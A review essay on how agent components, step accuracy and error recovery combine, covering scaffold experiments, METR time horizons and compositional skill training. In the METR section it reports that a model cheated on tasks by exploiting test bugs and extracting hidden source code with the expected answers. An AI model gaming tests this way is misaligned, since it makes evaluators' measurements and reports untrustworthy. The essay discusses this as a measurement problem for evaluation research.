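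On Claude Haiku 4.5, the choice of components made no visible difference. All eight combinations tested, from tools alone to the full set, scored between 0.395 and 0.398. The paper also reports a 5% loss from adding memory on Haiku, which cannot be right if every score lies in that range. Liu suggests that more capable models tolerate redundant instructions better. However, the three Llama and Claude models differ in architecture and training as well as size, so the results cannot establish a trend with size.

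The task may be responsible instead. HotpotQA dates from 2018 and GSM8K from 2021, and a four-step question-answering agent has little need for planning or memory. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a minimal scaffold with OpenCode, a full commercial-style one, on ten Qwen and DeepSeek models. When the models repaired reported faults in existing software, OpenCode's advantage fell from 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest. When they wrote whole programs from scratch, only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode. Stronger models may therefore need less scaffolding for some tasks but be the only models able to use it for others.

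Hu and colleagues then added components to the minimal scaffold, one at a time and then all together, and tested them on 200 programs. The full set raised Qwen3.7-Max from 42.9 to 50.3, more than any single component did, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scored highest with the full set, so full scaffolds do not always lose to their simplest parts. However, compressing the agent's history lowered Qwen's score by 4.9 points when it was the only addition, and Hu and colleagues did not test the full set without it, so a smaller set might have scored higher still. The design also cannot measure the interaction between any two components, because no condition contained exactly two.

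One compromise is to run only a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) uses eight of the 16 combinations of four components, chosen so that interactions between pairs cannot distort the estimates of each component's own effect. The drawback is that the interactions fall into groups, and the effects of interactions in the same group cannot be separated.

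### Components that do the same job

Two other factorial experiments from 2026 found negative interactions between components with overlapping functions. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, GPT-5.2 translated 400 theorems into Lean with every combination of three tools. Compiler feedback raised the share of faithful translations by 32.3 points on average. A search tool for looking up definitions added 12.4 points without the compiler but only 1.2 with it, an interaction of −11.1 points. Both tools draw on the same library, and the compiler's error messages already contain many of the names and types that the agent would otherwise search for.

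As noted earlier, the one-shot condition without tools could produce a negative interaction by itself, but four of the experiment's conditions allow a comparison without it. In these, the agent also had a translation model and always ran in a loop. Search added 11.5 points without the compiler and 1.75 with it. The interaction is still −9.75, so the one-shot condition explains little of it. Search also cut the number of compiler runs by more than a quarter, which the accuracy scores don't measure.

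Checking an answer and retrieving better material overlap in a similar way. Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, tested all 16 combinations of four features in a system that answers questions about long documents, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and grok-4.3. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Checking the finished answer for completeness added 0.51 points with ordinary document search, but only 0.27 when the system could also navigate by tables of contents. This interaction of −0.24 is tentative, because it was the only one of the 11 interactions distinguishable from noise, and it shrank when other models did the scoring. The system scored highest with all four features, at 4.35, but it scored 4.31 with the check alone, a difference smaller than the standard errors of about 0.1.

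Chong's completeness check improved performance, whereas the reflection prompt in Liu's HotpotQA agent reduced it. The reflection prompt has the agent judge whether it is making progress and decide how to respond. The completeness check divides the question into parts, looks for each part in the answer, and makes the system retrieve and rewrite whatever is missing. It therefore provides control as well as monitoring, which may be why it helped, although the two experiments also used different models and tasks.

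## Step accuracy and error recovery on long tasks

Chong's completeness check runs once, on a finished answer, but an agent working through a long task can go wrong at any of hundreds of steps. Its success depends on how often it errs and how many of its errors it repairs in time. In a simple model of long tasks, the gains from improving step accuracy and error recovery multiply each other, but it is harder to tell whether real agents behave like the model.

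### Errors and repairs over many steps

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any error ruins the task. The agent then succeeds with probability p^n, which is the product baseline with identical components. With p = 0.99 and n = 100, that is about 37%. If the agent catches and repairs a fraction r of its errors, only the rest can ruin the task, and the failure rate per step falls from 1 − p to

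(1 − p)(1 − r)

With r = 0.9, the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and success on 100 steps rises to about 90%. The number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing is roughly 0.69 divided by this failure rate.

| | Steps completed half the time | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.99, no repair | 69 | 37% | 0.004% |
| p = 0.995, no repair | 138 | 61% | 0.7% |
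| p = 0.99, r = 0.9 | 693 | 90% | 37% |
| p = 0.995, r = 0.9 | 1,386 | 95% | 61% |

Better step accuracy doubles the task length and repair multiplies it by ten, so together they multiply it by 20. The interaction is therefore zero on a logarithmic scale, but counted in steps it is 1,386 − 138 − 693 + 69 = +624. In success rates, its sign depends on the length of the task. At 100 steps, the interaction is −19 percentage points because repair alone leaves little room for improvement. At 1,000 steps, it is +23 points because better step accuracy alone barely raises the success rate. A developer who tested the two improvements only on short tasks would conclude that they partly duplicate each other.

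Repairing 90% of errors takes considerable ability, but lower repair rates also help. Raising the fraction of errors repaired, r, from 0 to 0.5 doubles the length of task a system can complete, as does raising it from 0.9 to 0.95.

The multiplication no longer holds if checking also spoils correct work, as it can when a model revises a single answer. If the check ruins just one correct step in 1,000, the 693 steps fall to about 348. Raising p to 0.995 then increases the figure by only a third, to 463, instead of doubling it as in the simple model. The simple model also assumes that r stays the same as p rises, but a better reasoner's remaining errors may be harder to fix.

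### Errors that lead to more errors

Another assumption is that each step is as reliable as the last. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and answered without writing out their reasoning.

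All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. If its error rate were constant, it would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, far higher than its error rate on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the task didn't require their extra knowledge.

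To find out why accuracy declined, Sinha and colleagues edited the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models of over 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect, while smaller ones had declined somewhat, presumably because of the length of the text. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell in large and small models alike. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

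Self-conditioning, in which an agent's earlier errors make its later steps less reliable, affects the outcome only if the task can still succeed after an error. When one mistake ruins the task, further mistakes make no difference, so p^n needs no correction for them. On tasks that allow recovery, repairing an error early should be worth more than the formula implies, because it also keeps the error from making later steps less reliable.

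Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, so they don't seem to have avoided self-conditioning by checking them. The history also excluded their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped.

Asking models to recheck the total at every turn worked less well. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text filled their context window (the amount of text a model can process at once), and accuracy collapsed. The formula does not account for rechecking using up context that the remaining steps need. The Qwen reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking. Showing an ordinary model only its most recent turns was more effective, but this works only when the task does not depend on older information.

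Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words in a single turn and looked for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the 1-trillion-parameter Kimi K2 could handle no more than six words. With written reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5 erred at a constant rate, its result would imply one unrepaired error in about 9,750 steps. But the test scored only the final sum, so a model could have made errors and fixed them along the way, and a long list may reflect a high p, a high r or both.

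Sinha and colleagues examined annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, such as an agent repeating the same useless search. They acknowledge that judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective.

### A constant failure rate

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve relating a model's success rate to task length. The model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

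In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Its success rate would then have a half-life. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.32 of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

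Ord took the fit as a sign that tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. The first inference is reasonable, but the second does not follow from the curve, because an agent that repairs 90% of its errors at every step also has a constant failure rate, only a lower one.

The prediction fits later data less well. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. It therefore failed on short tasks much more often than its 50% horizon would imply if its failure rate were constant over the course of a task.

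Variation in difficulty between tasks of the same length could account for this. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 18 hours on 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the other 40%. Its failure rate is constant within every task, but over the whole set its 80% horizon is 28 minutes and its 50% horizon is 4 hours 46 minutes, almost the same as Opus 4.5's. The hard tasks lower the success rate at short lengths, and the easy ones keep it from falling as fast at long lengths. Many other mixtures would fit as well.

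METR's results for GPT-5 are direct evidence that difficulty varies this much. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, so if every task had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would always succeed on only 1.6% of them.

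A second explanation is that the failure rate falls as an agent gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter k to Ord's model:

success rate = exp(−(t/T)^k)

Here t is the task's length and T sets the overall scale. The failure rate is constant if k = 1 and falls over time if k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9. For humans, k was about 0.37. Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably do not have a constant failure rate.

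The ratio of the two horizons under this curve is 0.32^(1/k), or 0.15 for k = 0.6. A ratio of 0.09 requires a k of about 0.48, but Hamilton's fit gave Opus 4.5 a k similar to those of other models. This puzzled Ord, who suspected noise.

Hamilton suggests that humans have a lower k because they are better at correcting errors. That may be true, but the mixture described above can produce a falling failure rate without any error correction, because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks by the time it reaches the longer lengths. Ord had raised this possibility in 2025. Another problem is that the human figure combines people of different ability.

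The conversion from human time to difficulty may also be at fault. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates how difficult tasks of each length were for AI from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. A constant failure rate cannot produce that plateau, since a 30-minute task would contain 15 times as many chances to fail as a 2-minute one. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes lies near the end of the plateau, where a small change in success rate corresponds to a large change in length. The ratio of 0.09 is therefore probably not very stable.

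The data also don't show which curve to use. The Weibull curve fitted better for seven of the language models in Hamilton's analysis, and METR's curve fitted better for the other seven. The two curves give similar results for success rates between 20% and 80% but diverge at very high success rates. According to Ord, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the one from METR's curve. Neither curve therefore gives a dependable horizon for a company that needs 99% reliability.

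### The latest time horizons

METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that 50% horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the rise mainly to greater reliability (higher p) and a better ability to adapt to mistakes (higher r), together with better reasoning and tool use.

Rising horizons are consistent with that account, but also with others. A horizon could double because the system makes half as many errors, because it repairs half of them, or because it improves by a smaller amount at both. Under the simple model, all three give exactly the same curve. Telling them apart requires a record of the errors within each attempt, which a success rate doesn't provide.

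The newest time-horizon estimates are also very uncertain. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so it had too few failures to establish an upper limit. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

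For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended mostly on how METR scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent scaffold, and calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
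|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as failures treats the model as unable to do a task it may never have honestly attempted, so the estimate partly measures what the model tends to do rather than what it can do.

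Whether an agent can recover from an error depends partly on the kind of task. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticises METR's tasks as unrealistic and quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work, which includes that very few of them punish mistakes. An agent that breaks a program in a test environment can usually read the error message and try again, whereas one that sends the wrong payment may not be able to undo it. Time horizons measured on tasks where mistakes can be fixed will therefore overstate what the same agent can do where they are permanent, even if it makes no more of them.

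*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes new results that METR published in November 2026, which add much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. One possible reason is that the model has no program or test for finding flaws in its design, which would keep r low. Training is also harder without such a signal, so p may be low too.

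Figures from companies' own work suggest the same. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This is a commentator's comparison of two quite different sets of tasks, but messy work would probably produce more errors and give fewer clear signs of them.

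### Recovery measured in agents

Several researchers in 2026 counted errors and repairs separately within agents' attempts. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,259 records of agents using websites and desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. In one example, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure city into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake one step later, and reopened the airline's site.

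The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors without help, or 52%. Half of the recoveries on desktop tasks took two steps or fewer, though the slowest took 78. These are the desktop results by model, with the errors per attempt calculated from the published counts:

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 304 | 339 | 343 |
| Errors per attempt | 1.93 | 1.01 | 0.79 |
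| Share of errors repaired | 45.6% | 65.9% | 60.9% |
| Unrepaired errors per attempt | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per attempt as Claude 3.7 and repaired a larger share of them, so it left only a third as many unrepaired. Neither improvement alone would have reduced unrepaired errors that much. The number of unrepaired errors is by definition the number of errors times the share left unrepaired, but the counts show that both factors improved between two models from the same company, which a time horizon could not have shown. However, errors per attempt is only a rough substitute for 1 − p because the attempts may have differed in length.

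The repair rates are well below the 90% in the earlier example. A repair rate of 45.6% multiplies the length of task an agent can complete by 1.8, and a rate of 65.9% multiplies it by 2.9.

Duan and colleagues also found that agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they had repaired every error, 18.0% when they had repaired some, and 20.6% when they had repaired none. Partial repair was no better than none, which fits the assumption that a single remaining error can ruin a task, although that assumption is too strict. About a fifth of the attempts with unrepaired errors succeeded, and 40% of those with every error repaired failed. The comparison is also observational. Errors on easy tasks are probably easier to repair, and those tasks are also easier to complete for other reasons, so the gap of about 40 points overstates the effect of recovery.

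After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of other types. Duan and colleagues interpret this as agents reusing what they had learned. But every pair in the comparison began with a successful repair, which selects for errors the agent could already fix. Showing that the first repair helped would require comparing later errors that followed a repair with similar errors that didn't.

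Recovery can be much rarer in small models. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B made errors in 79% of attempts on one test of tool use and 96% on another, and later corrected only 18.7% of its faulty steps. By the formula, this rate of correction lengthens the tasks it can complete by a factor of 1.2. Another language model did the judging, and the tasks differed from those of Duan and colleagues, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable.

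An experiment on the interaction would have to switch recovery on and off in agents that differ in step accuracy. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this by letting agents undo mistakes. The system saves matching copies of the agent's context and its working environment, so the agent can return to a point before an error and try again with information from the failed attempt. Success rates rose across several models, but even an equal rise in percentage points would not be evidence that the effects of step accuracy and recovery multiply. The simple model predicts that adding the same r multiplies the length of task an agent can complete by the same factor, whether the agent is careless or careful. Testing that requires running both kinds of agent on tasks of many lengths.

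## Training experiments in which learned skills must be combined

Researchers who train a small model on artificial data can choose which skills it learns and which combinations to hold back for testing. This gives them far more control than they would have with a released agent, because nobody can make such an agent more accurate at each step without changing its other abilities. Their experiments mostly confirm that a model fails at a combination of skills until it has learned each one. Learning each skill is often not enough, though, and language models usually also need some practice at combining skills.

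### An image model with three skills

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise, to draw a single circle or triangle from a three-digit code. The digits set the shape, colour (red or blue) and size (large or small), which allows eight combinations. The training images covered only four: a large red circle and the three combinations that differ from it in one property. To draw a small blue triangle, the model had to change all three properties at once, which no training image had shown.

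During each pass through the 5,000 training images, Okawa and colleagues had the model draw 50 images for each code. Three classifiers estimated the probabilities that the shape, colour and size were right, and the joint score was the product of those probabilities. The model learned the four familiar combinations first. At around the 20th pass, it got the colour right in combinations one change away from a familiar one. The small blue triangle, two changes away, appeared suddenly at around the 40th pass.

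The model could draw rough shapes and sizes by the fourth pass, but it kept drawing almost everything in red, the most common colour in the training images. So the joint score for the small blue triangle stayed low until the model could reliably turn shapes blue.

### How steady progress produces a late jump

Okawa and colleagues explain the jump with a simple law. Suppose a model has to learn n skills, and in each training step it has the same probability p of learning any skill it still lacks. The chance that it lacks a given skill after t steps is (1 − p)^t, so the chance that it has the skill is 1 − (1 − p)^t. If it learns the skills independently and never forgets one, the chance that it has all n is

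P(n) = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.1, the law gives these figures:

| Training steps | One skill | All of five skills |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 12% |
| 20 | 88% | 52% |
| 30 | 96% | 81% |
| 40 | 99% | 93% |

A single skill improves fastest at the start and then more slowly. The five-skill combination barely improves at first and improves fastest around step 15, when the chance of having each skill is about 80%. Someone who tested only the combination would see a long period of failure and then a rapid rise, even though learning of the individual skills had not sped up.

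The time needed to acquire a whole set of skills grows more slowly than the number of skills in it. The chance of having the whole set passes 50% at step 7 for one skill, step 20 for five and step 35 for 25. Each fivefold increase in the number of skills adds about 15 steps, so a model that is learning many skills in parallel should gain many combinations within a fairly short period.

The law applies the product baseline to training time, so it involves no interaction on a logarithmic scale. It fits the image experiment only loosely, because it assumes that all skills are equally hard to learn, and the model learned colour much later than shape and size. Once the scores for shape and size are close to 100%, the product of the three scores is almost equal to the score for colour. Much of the jump may therefore come from the slow learning of colour, which would look the same under a weakest-link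 pattern.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

The same arithmetic is central to a dispute about language models. Wei and colleagues (2022) collected examples of abilities that emerge with scale and argued that they could not be predicted from the results of small models. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that many of these jumps come from the metric, since a test may give credit only for a fully correct answer. If errors in the digits of a five-digit sum are independent, raising accuracy per digit from 65% to 88% raises the share of fully correct answers from 12% to 52%, as with the five skills above.

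The improvement is real even if the metric explains the shape of the curve, because a customer cannot use an invoice total with one wrong digit. The criticism matters more for forecasting, since a developer who tracks accuracy per digit can predict the improvement, provided that accuracy on the full number follows from accuracy on its digits.

Okawa and colleagues found the same contrast in the image model. A score that added up the three properties rose smoothly, while their product rose suddenly. They consider the additive score deceptive, which is reasonable for this task because a small red triangle does not satisfy a request for a blue one. But multiplying three smoothly rising estimates will produce a sudden rise by construction. A stricter test of the multiplicative claim would judge each image as a whole and compare the result with the product.

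The choice of metric cannot explain a joint result that falls well below the product baseline. The law cannot explain one either, because it assumes that a model that has learned every part can also combine them. One of Okawa and colleagues' own runs casts doubt on that assumption. The code for "small" appeared in the training data only with the code for a triangle, and when they requested a small circle, the model drew a small triangle. It had apparently learned "small" and "triangle" as a single property. Further training on missing combinations did not fix the problem and sometimes overwrote what the model had already learned.

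### Recalling facts and reading them

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, taught a language model to recall facts from its training and to read facts from its prompt, then tested whether it could use both skills in one answer. They invented biographies of people linked by 39 relations, such as spouse, boss and best friend, so the model could not already know the answers. They randomly chose which relations the model had to memorise and which it would find in the prompt.

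A combined question uses both kinds. For example, the prompt might name a magazine's new chief editor, and the question might ask for the occupation of the editor's business partner, which the model has to recall. Each question followed a chain of two to five relations, and the test had three levels:

- **Familiar sequence:** the combined training questions had used the same relations in the same order, but about other people.
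- **New sequence:** the relations were familiar, but their order was new.
- **New relation:** at least one relation had not appeared in any training question.

The model was Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters. It first learned by imitating worked answers. In some conditions it then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward for each right final answer. These are its scores on combined questions:

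| Training | Familiar sequence | New sequence | New relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked answers for the separate skills | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on the separate skills | 28.4% | 28.3% | 27.9% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on combined questions | 73.1% | 60.9% | 50.9% |
| Worked answers for combined questions only | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |
| Worked answers for all three kinds of question | 80.1% | 62.9% | 43.3% |

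After learning the two skills separately, the model could not answer most combined questions, and reinforcement learning on the separate skills helped little. Reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions roughly doubled all three scores. The model that had imitated only combined answers did best on familiar sequences but failed on most questions with a new relation. Its exact score on those questions is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere reports it as 7.8% and as 26.1%.

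Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine two skills in new ways, but only if the model already has both. Models that had learned only recall or only reading before the same reinforcement learning generalised much less well than models that had learned both. Models that had instead imitated a small number of answers combining the two skills also generalised much less well, although their scores before reinforcement learning were similar. These results support the claim that both skills matter, but the comparison did not include a model that had learned neither, so the size of their interaction cannot be calculated.

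Starting with the separate skills helped mainly with new relations. After reinforcement learning, the model that started with the separate skills scored 48.8% on new relations over three training runs, compared with 31.5% for one that started with combined answers. On new sequences, they scored 66.3% and 67.5%, respectively. With a small Llama model, starting with the separate skills raised the score on new relations from 17.1% to 36.9% but lowered it on new sequences from 71.5% to 58.8%. Reinforcement learning doesn't seem necessary, since imitating a mixture of all three kinds of question gave 43.3% on new relations.

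Reinforcement learning may have created an ability or made a rare one common, as it seems to do with checking. To test this, Cheng and colleagues let each model try every question up to 512 times and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. Among models that had learned the skills separately, the one with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of the one without it even at 512 attempts, but the difference almost vanished by 32 attempts for the model that had imitated combined answers.

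The lasting difference has been interpreted as a sign of a new skill, but the test can't distinguish a new skill from one that was very rare before. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the right chain of facts would succeed within 512 attempts only 5% of the time.

### Practising single operations

He, Li and colleagues (2026) seem to reach a less encouraging conclusion in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained models to update data structures, the forms in which programs store information, such as lists and trees. In a single-operation task, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, giving [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a combined task, the model must carry out a series of operations and is scored only on the final state.

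One copy of Qwen3-4B practised single operations and another practised combined tasks, for the same number of training steps. Training used problems of size 5 to 10, and the tests went up to size 30. He and colleagues report these results mainly as charts, for three kinds of combination:

| Combined task | Trained on single operations | Trained on combined tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating one operation | Slight improvement | Clear improvement |
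| Mixing insertions and deletions | Little or no improvement | Clear improvement |
| Splitting a list, solving each part and merging the results | Little improvement, with accuracy soon near zero as problems grew | Much better, but with a steep decline on larger problems |

The failure on the last task is striking because every version of the model could perform the task's individual operations almost perfectly. Training on combined tasks preserved or improved performance on single operations, so transfer from combined tasks to single operations worked much better than the reverse. Two other models, from the OLMo and Llama families, showed the same pattern on mixed insertions and deletions.

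Part of the explanation is that errors accumulate, as they do in long agent tasks. But a chain of operations can also lead a model into situations that were rare when it practised the operations separately. He and colleagues combine the two effects in a bound:

failure rate on combined tasks ≤ C × error rate on single operations

C is a coverage factor. It is at least the number of steps, and it grows if the steps lead to situations that were rare in single-operation practice. The bound does not apply if any of these situations never came up in practice. This can happen when a task splits into branches and the model has to choose which to work on next, because a single operation never requires that choice.

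An extreme case shows why average accuracy can mislead. Suppose a model has to insert 20 numbers into an empty list, one after another. It always succeeds when the list has 0 to 18 items and always fails when it has 19. On single insertions spread evenly over these 20 lengths, it scores 95%, so the product baseline for all 20 insertions is 0.95^20 = 36%. But the model fails the full task every time, because the last insertion is always into a 19-item list. The gap arises because the average doesn't show that all the errors occur at one length, not because combining the insertions made the model worse at any of them.

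The experiment gave both kinds of training the same number of steps, which is a weakness because each combined task contained several operations. The model therefore got more practice at the operations themselves, as well as practice at combining them. The extra practice may explain some of the gain on lists, but it is a poor explanation for the gain on splitting and merging, where the model had almost nothing left to learn about the individual operations.

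In a small pilot, He and colleagues found the same pattern when models had to call software tools. Training on 300 requests that needed one call did not generalise well to requests that needed several, such as looking up the weather in more than one city. These calls hardly depend on each other, so accumulated errors and unfamiliar situations seem less likely to be the whole cause. A model rewarded only for single calls might learn to stop after one.

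### What each experiment trained

The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning worked when it used combined questions. When it used only the separate skills, the model still answered only about 28% of combined questions. Training on only the separate skills also failed for He and colleagues.

The models also differed in what they already knew. Cheng and colleagues had to teach their model invented facts before it could combine them. He and colleagues started with models that could already follow instructions and perform many of the operations, so those models probably had most of the necessary skills before reinforcement learning began. Together, the results favour teaching a model the facts or skills first and then giving it practice at combining them.

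That practice needn't cover every combination. Cheng and colleagues' model learned from some sequences of relations and then handled others, and 50 combined examples were enough for a noticeable improvement. By contrast, when He and colleagues tested models on tasks that needed a new operation, such as dividing points in a plane by one coordinate, practice on simpler structures helped only a little. Cheng and colleagues' success with new relations is consistent with this, because their model had already learned what "adviser" means in its original training, and only using the relation in a chain was new.

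Training on mathematics gave a similar result. For *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two mathematical skills separately, then tested it on problems that needed both. Accuracy on the separate skills often rose above 69%. On one of them, counting the regions formed by rotating a polygon, it rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. On the combined problems, most gains were 6 points or less. The best two pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing either skill in a pairing with a related one made the gain much smaller.

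Some of these tests require more than the two skills. In one of them, the model had practised finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and finding the real roots of polynomials. It then had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4

The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so a model that looks for real roots shared by both polynomials will miss it. The model has to factorise the polynomials or realise that repeated division with remainder, a method for whole numbers, also works for polynomials. Reinforcement learning did not improve performance on problems of this kind, but the model may have lacked that idea rather than the ability to combine two skills.

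Sun and colleagues chose such problems to test whether a model could integrate skills rather than just apply one after the other. This makes *OMEGA* a poor test of the product baseline, though a demanding one of mathematical flexibility. The model also had not always learned the component skills. After training, it still solved only 22% of pattern-matching problems, so it could not be expected to do well on a combination that includes them.

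### Known facts that a model fails to join

Two-hop questions test the product baseline more directly. To give the occupation of Amina Khan's business partner, a model has to find out who the partner is and then what that person does. If it gets each fact right 90% of the time, the product baseline is 81%, and a score below 80% means the model has trouble joining the facts.

Xu, Shi and Liang (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, tested tasks with the same structure, but taught the skills through examples in the prompt instead of training. In one task, an asterisk marked a word to capitalise, and brackets marked two words to swap. The prompts contained ten examples, with no intermediate steps. Nine Llama and Mistral models capitalised correctly at least 98% of the time and swapped correctly 100% of the time. When they had to do both, they scored between 0% and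 42%, against a product baseline of at least 98%.

Eight of the nine models scored at least 95% on the combined task after seeing examples of it, so they were capable of doing it. They also did much better when the two operations applied to different parts of the input. For example, the largest Llama 2 model scored 97% at capitalising a word and adding one to a number beside it, close to its product baseline of 99%. The models struggled most when one operation had to work on the result of the other. Larger models weren't consistently better at this, and the tests cover only older open models.

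Adding more examples of the separate skills can interfere with performance on the combined task, even though each example demonstrates a skill that the task requires. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on the same kinds of task. When they increased the number of examples of each skill from 2 to 30, Llama-13B's average accuracy on the combined tasks fell by 7.5%. The models often carried out only one of the two operations, and the more examples of an operation they had seen, the more often they did that one alone.

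Models can still fail to combine skills when they write out the intermediate step, even though this lets them read the first result before starting on the second. Cheng and colleagues' models wrote out each fact on the way to the answer, and their scores allow a rough comparison with the product baseline. On new sequences, a model that had learned only recall answered 82.3% of recall questions correctly, and one that had learned only reading answered 95.5% of reading questions correctly. The product of these scores is 79%, but the model that had learned both skills answered only 28.2% of the combined questions correctly.

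The comparison is rough because the two single-skill scores come from separate models. But even if the two skills never failed on the same question, the score would be 78%, so the gap is too large to be explained by how the failures overlap. Reinforcement learning on combined questions raised the score to 60.9%, closing about two thirds of the gap.

Cheng and colleagues analysed the model's written steps on questions that it got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, 86% of the first errors involved a fact that was in the prompt, and they came early in the chain. The model often made up such a fact instead of reading it, so writing out the step didn't help. Afterwards, 70% of the first errors involved a fact that the model had to recall, typically at the last step. This suggests that the model had learned to use the prompt when it needed to, and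 that its main remaining weakness was recalling facts.

Once the model had practised combining skills, longer chains lowered its accuracy about as much as the product baseline predicts, or less. It correctly answered 59.8% of two-hop questions that included a new relation, which implies about 77% accuracy per hop if every hop is equally hard. The product baseline for five-hop questions is then 28%, and the model answered 30.4% correctly.

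The form of the written steps also matters. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that adding intermediate results to the combined examples in a prompt did not reliably help, because the models could match single-skill examples to the wrong step. Accuracy improved when they rewrote each single-skill example as a combined example with a step marked as missing, which showed the model where the skill belonged.

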